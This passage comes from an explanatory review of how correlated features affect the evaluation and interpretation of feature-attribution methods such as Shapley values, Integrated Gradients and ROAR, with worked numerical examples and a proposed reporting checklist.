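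Filling in realistic values avoids this problem, but it can also change which attribution scores better. Suppose a test compares each attribution with the fall in output when that feature disappears. For the record (1, 1) and the model f = x2, the results are:

| Deleted feature | Fall if the average replaces it | Fall if a likely value replaces it | Marginal attribution | Conditional attribution |
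|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| x2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |

When the test replaces features with their averages, the marginal attributions match the falls exactly, while the conditional ones have a mean squared error of 0.2. When it replaces them with likely values, the marginal error is 0.4 and the conditional error is again 0.2. The attribution that fills in absent features in a similar way to the test scores better, as in Chen and colleagues' loan study.

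Deletion and insertion tests can also contradict each other when features are redundant. Suppose a model returns the larger of two identical features, and both equal 1. Deleting either one leaves the output at 1, so neither seems to matter. But inserting either one into an input of zeros raises the output from 0 to 1, so each seems sufficient on its own.

### Retraining without the removed features

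*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It removes the highest-ranked features from every record, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on altered inputs, it no longer has to extrapolate when it is tested on them. In a check on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75 per cent of the features had been removed and the test began to remove informative ones.

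However, a retrained model can recover a removed feature from its neighbours. The paper notes that if several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them have been removed. A small fall in accuracy can therefore mean either that the removed features were irrelevant or that the remaining ones carry the same information.

Neighbouring pixels are correlated, so this matters for images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When Integrated Gradients or either of two other methods was used to select which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70 per cent of them were gone. It fell sooner with methods that produce smoother maps. The researchers suspected that smoothness itself was helping, so they blurred their own method's maps. The method's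 score then rose to about the level of the two best methods.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) describe a problem with the ROAR test in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Scores often improved when they applied fixed operations such as blurring to a map, even though these operations use neither the model nor the data and so can't add information about the model. Blurrier maps tended to score better on three image datasets, and also on ROAD, a variant of the test. Correlation between neighbouring pixels probably explains this. If a map marks scattered pixels, the retrained network can infer the removed pixels from their neighbours, whereas removing the pixels marked by a blurred map takes out whole patches.

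ROAR also evaluates a series of new models, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, rather than the model that the attribution explains. Its results therefore indicate which features are important in the dataset. If the original model relies on one of two identical columns, removing that column makes the model useless, but a retrained model switches to the other. ROAR would give the column little importance, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the data contain, but not for someone auditing the original model.

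### Agreement between methods

Attribution methods often disagree in practice, which makes it hard to check an attribution by running several methods and trusting whatever they agree on. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Such disagreement need not mean that any method has made an error, because methods with different value functions answer different questions. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking three things before concluding that two methods really disagree:

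1. They explain the same output, such as a probability or its log-odds, using the same features or groups.
2. They use the same value function and the same baseline.
3. Neither result changes much with a larger number of samples or integration steps.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an attribution is correct, because the methods can share a weakness. For the model 2·x1 − x2, marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both attributed 2 to x1 and −1 to x2, although the two features were identical.

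Using several measures of an attribution's quality doesn't necessarily help. Sarpong and Commey report that popular measures correlate weakly with each other, and that the method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another.

### How correlation affects the Shapley ranking

People often use Shapley values only to rank features. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, asked whether the ranking puts the most informative features first. They sort the features by the absolute size of their attributions and calculate the expected prediction given the top k features, for every k. Their measure, AUP, adds up the distances between these expectations and the actual prediction:

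AUP = Σ | f(x) − E[ f(X) | the top k features ] |

A lower AUP is better, because it means that a few top features nearly determine the prediction.

One of their examples is the model 1.5·x1 + x2, where the features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. By their criterion, the better feature is the one that leaves the smaller error when only that feature is known. The table applies this criterion to the record (−0.5, 1), for which the model predicts 0.25.

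| Correlation | Error knowing only x1 | Error knowing only x2 | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.05 | −0.95 | 1.20 |
| 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.65 | −1.35 | 1.60 |

The Shapley value always ranks x2 first, but at a correlation of 0.6, x1 is more useful for estimating the prediction. Kwon and Zou compared correlations of 0.2 and 0.6 for this model and for 0.5·x1 + x2, and in both models the set of records that the Shapley value ranked wrongly was larger at 0.6. Such errors can't occur in a linear model with two independent features that average zero, because the error from not knowing a feature equals the size of its Shapley value.

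Another test used linear models with 100 equally correlated features, conditional Shapley values and 100 test records. Ranking features by what each adds once all the others are known gave a lower AUP than ranking them by Shapley value. The gap was larger at a correlation of 0.6, where the scores were 1.49 and 1.65 respectively. But the contribution a feature makes when added last is the hardest to estimate from data.

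Kwon and Zou therefore propose WeightedSHAP. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, whereas WeightedSHAP chooses the weights that minimise AUP or another measure selected by the user. If equal weights are among the options, it can't do worse than the Shapley value on that measure. At a correlation of 0.6, it lowered AUP to 0.77. On eight real datasets, its rankings also recovered boosted trees' predictions with fewer features than the Shapley value's rankings did. However, it gives up the efficiency property.

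AUP reflects one choice of how to judge a ranking. It fills in absent features conditionally and scores rankings higher when a few top features are enough to approximate the prediction. By this measure, a feature that the model uses heavily can deserve a low rank if a feature above it carries the same information. An auditor looking for every feature the model uses would want a different ranking. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate attributions.

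### What an attribution can't reveal about nearby behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) examines what a user can infer from an attribution about the model's behaviour near the case it explains. Its theorem covers methods that are complete (another word for efficient) and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties.

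The theorem also assumes that the model could be any of a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet, and that the baseline isn't concentrated around the case being explained. Under these assumptions, an attribution can be no better than random guessing for answering questions about nearby behaviour. For any rule that answers yes or no based on the attribution, the guaranteed rate of correct answers when the truth is yes and the guaranteed rate when it is no add up to at most 1, a total that always answering yes also achieves.

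For example, if a model has a single feature with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| The smaller of 2x and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| The smaller of 3x and 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

All three models give the feature an attribution of 1, but a small increase in the feature raises one model's output, lowers another's and leaves the third's unchanged. The theorem therefore applies to recourse, where a rejected applicant wants to know whether raising a feature would help. It also applies to checking whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore. In experiments on such tasks, Bilodeau and colleagues found that common attribution methods often performed close to random guessing.

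They also show that a user with a well-specified question can answer it by running the model repeatedly. In the table, one extra run at 1.1 distinguishes the three models. Larger changes to the input take more runs, because the output might rise and then fall between the tested points. When features are correlated, the question must also specify what else changes, such as whether an applicant's debts would stay the same if her income rose.

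The proof covers marginal Shapley values, and Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional ones to future work. But the two are equal when features are independent, so conditional values have the same problem in that case.

The theorem concerns what users can infer from an attribution, and it would still hold if every method agreed. Later papers describe it differently. Sarpong and Commey present it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties, so disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The models in the table have at most one bend, so attributions can fail to reveal nearby behaviour even when the model is simple. You et al., however, summarise the theorem as showing that linear explanations can't capture highly complex models, and argue that their own result is more surprising because it concerns simple ones.

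### Too little data and wrong assumptions

Even after choosing the conditional value function, an analyst has to estimate it. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, divide the error of such an estimate into two parts:

estimate − truth = (estimate − limit) + (limit − truth)

An estimated attribution can differ from the truth in two ways. Observation bias is the gap between the estimate and the attribution the method would give with unlimited data, and it comes from having too few records. Structural bias is the gap between that unlimited-data attribution and the truth, and it comes from wrong assumptions, such as treating correlated features as independent. More data reduces observation bias but not structural bias.

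In one example, the model is f = 10·x2, with two independent features and 100 records. One record, (5, 1), has a far higher x1 than all the others. A method that estimates the expected output at x1 = 5 by averaging over exactly matching records has only this record to use, so it returns 10. It then gives x1 an attribution of 5, although the correct value is zero. Assuming independence would have given the right answer here, but it causes structural bias when features are correlated. An analyst therefore often has to choose between more of this bias and more error from having too few matching records.

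Nobody can measure structural bias directly in real data, because the true conditional distribution is unknown. Zhao and colleagues instead estimated how often a method creates unrealistic records. They trained a classifier to distinguish real records from artificial ones, and counted a record as unrealistic if the classifier's score for it being real was below 0.3.

| Values for absent features | Bicycle rentals | Census income |
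|---|---|---|
| Taken together from another record (marginal) | 54% | 45% |
| Fixed baseline | 67% | 76% |
| Each taken from a different record | 76% | 69% |
| Uniformly random | 87% | 90% |

The percentages depend on the classifier and the cutoff, but they suggest that marginal attributions for these two datasets rely heavily on extrapolation. They don't measure how wrong the attributions are, because a model may extrapolate well.

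In another test, the census data included weekly working time twice, in hours and in minutes. Marginal attributions credited only the hours. A neural surrogate, which estimates the conditional value function, credited both, but unequally. Zhao and colleagues count both results as errors because the two columns carry identical information. But if the model used only the hours, the marginal result describes it correctly.

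The surrogate also made errors on rare values. Zhao and colleagues added a column of random noise that was usually near 0 but near 10 in one record out of a thousand. When they explained records with values near 10, the surrogate gave the noise high importance, even though it was trained on the whole training set of more than 15,000 bicycle records or 32,000 census records. A good average fit can therefore hide large errors for unusual people, who may be the most likely to ask for an explanation.

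### Rankings in data that resemble credit records

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino tested common methods on simulated data designed to resemble credit-risk and economic data. The post gives their views, not the Bank's. The data had 50,000 records with 50 features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and had a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 in the other. Cickovic and Serafino trained a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies.

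Across 500 repetitions with independent features, the rank correlation between the rankings and the true coefficients was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, the median correlation was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. Features among the three most important sometimes ranked outside the top ten.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that even mild correlation makes these methods unreliable. The median correlation of 0.20 is mild, but the data also included some strongly correlated pairs, which may have caused much of the unreliability. The comparison also combines two kinds of error. A model may have learned to use the wrong feature, or the explanation may have misdescribed what the model learned. Both matter to someone who wants to know what drives the outcome, but only the second is a fault of the explanation.

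They recommend grouping features into meaningful clusters and explaining each cluster, but acknowledge that defining the clusters can be a research task in itself. They consider conditional and causal Shapley values largely impractical for routine use because these are computationally demanding and fragile with many features.

### Reading attributions as effects in the real world

Researchers often treat attributions as findings about the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. Of these, 42 per cent clearly used the results to draw conclusions about the data instead of the model, for example that a feature has a positive effect on customer satisfaction. Another 15 per cent used ambiguous language.

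To test such conclusions, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications in which the features had known effects on approval, and trained a neural network that classified 86 per cent of new cases correctly. SHAP identified the signs of these effects no better than random numbers did. For one married applicant, SHAP gave marriage a negative value, although being married raised the chance of approval in the simulation.

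Much of this failure has nothing to do with correlation. In a linear model, a helpful feature gets a negative marginal attribution whenever its value is below average, as fertiliser did in the wheat example. The dose was 10 kilograms below average and its attribution was −0.2, so dividing −0.2 by −10 recovers the positive coefficient, 0.02. When Ragodos and colleagues made this correction, the average rank correlation between SHAP values and the true effects rose from near 0 to about 0.6.

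Correlation accounted for part of the remaining error. In the original simulation, an applicant's credit score depended on several other features, and having a cosigner depended on being married. When Ragodos and colleagues made all the features independent, the corrected SHAP rankings became much more accurate, and LIME's improved by about 0.2. Their definition of a true effect includes a feature's effects through other features. Marginal attributions leave out these indirect effects by design, so even a perfect model could fail this part of the test. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use attributions only to suggest hypotheses, and then test them in other ways.

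### What to report

Sarpong and Commey, in their July 2026 survey, propose that every study using attributions report ten things:

1. the model, how it was trained, and which output the attribution explains
2. what counts as a feature, and any grouping or smoothing
3. the baseline or reference data
4. the value function
5. the path or the method of sampling coalitions
6. which mathematical properties the attribution satisfies
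7. the number of samples and the resulting uncertainty
8. the result of a check such as randomising the model's weights
9. at least one measure of faithfulness to the model and one of stability
10. known problems that apply to the data or method.

The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. Items 2 to 4 cover the choices that matter most under correlation. Item 9 is harder to interpret because correlation can also distort the measures of faithfulness.

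Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model that has 14 features. In their sample report, they state that the attributions are marginal, that the reference data are 1,000 training records, and that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. A lender can see from this where the explanation may be fragile, but not how fragile it is. To find out, the lender could also compute conditional attributions, or a single attribution for the two features together.
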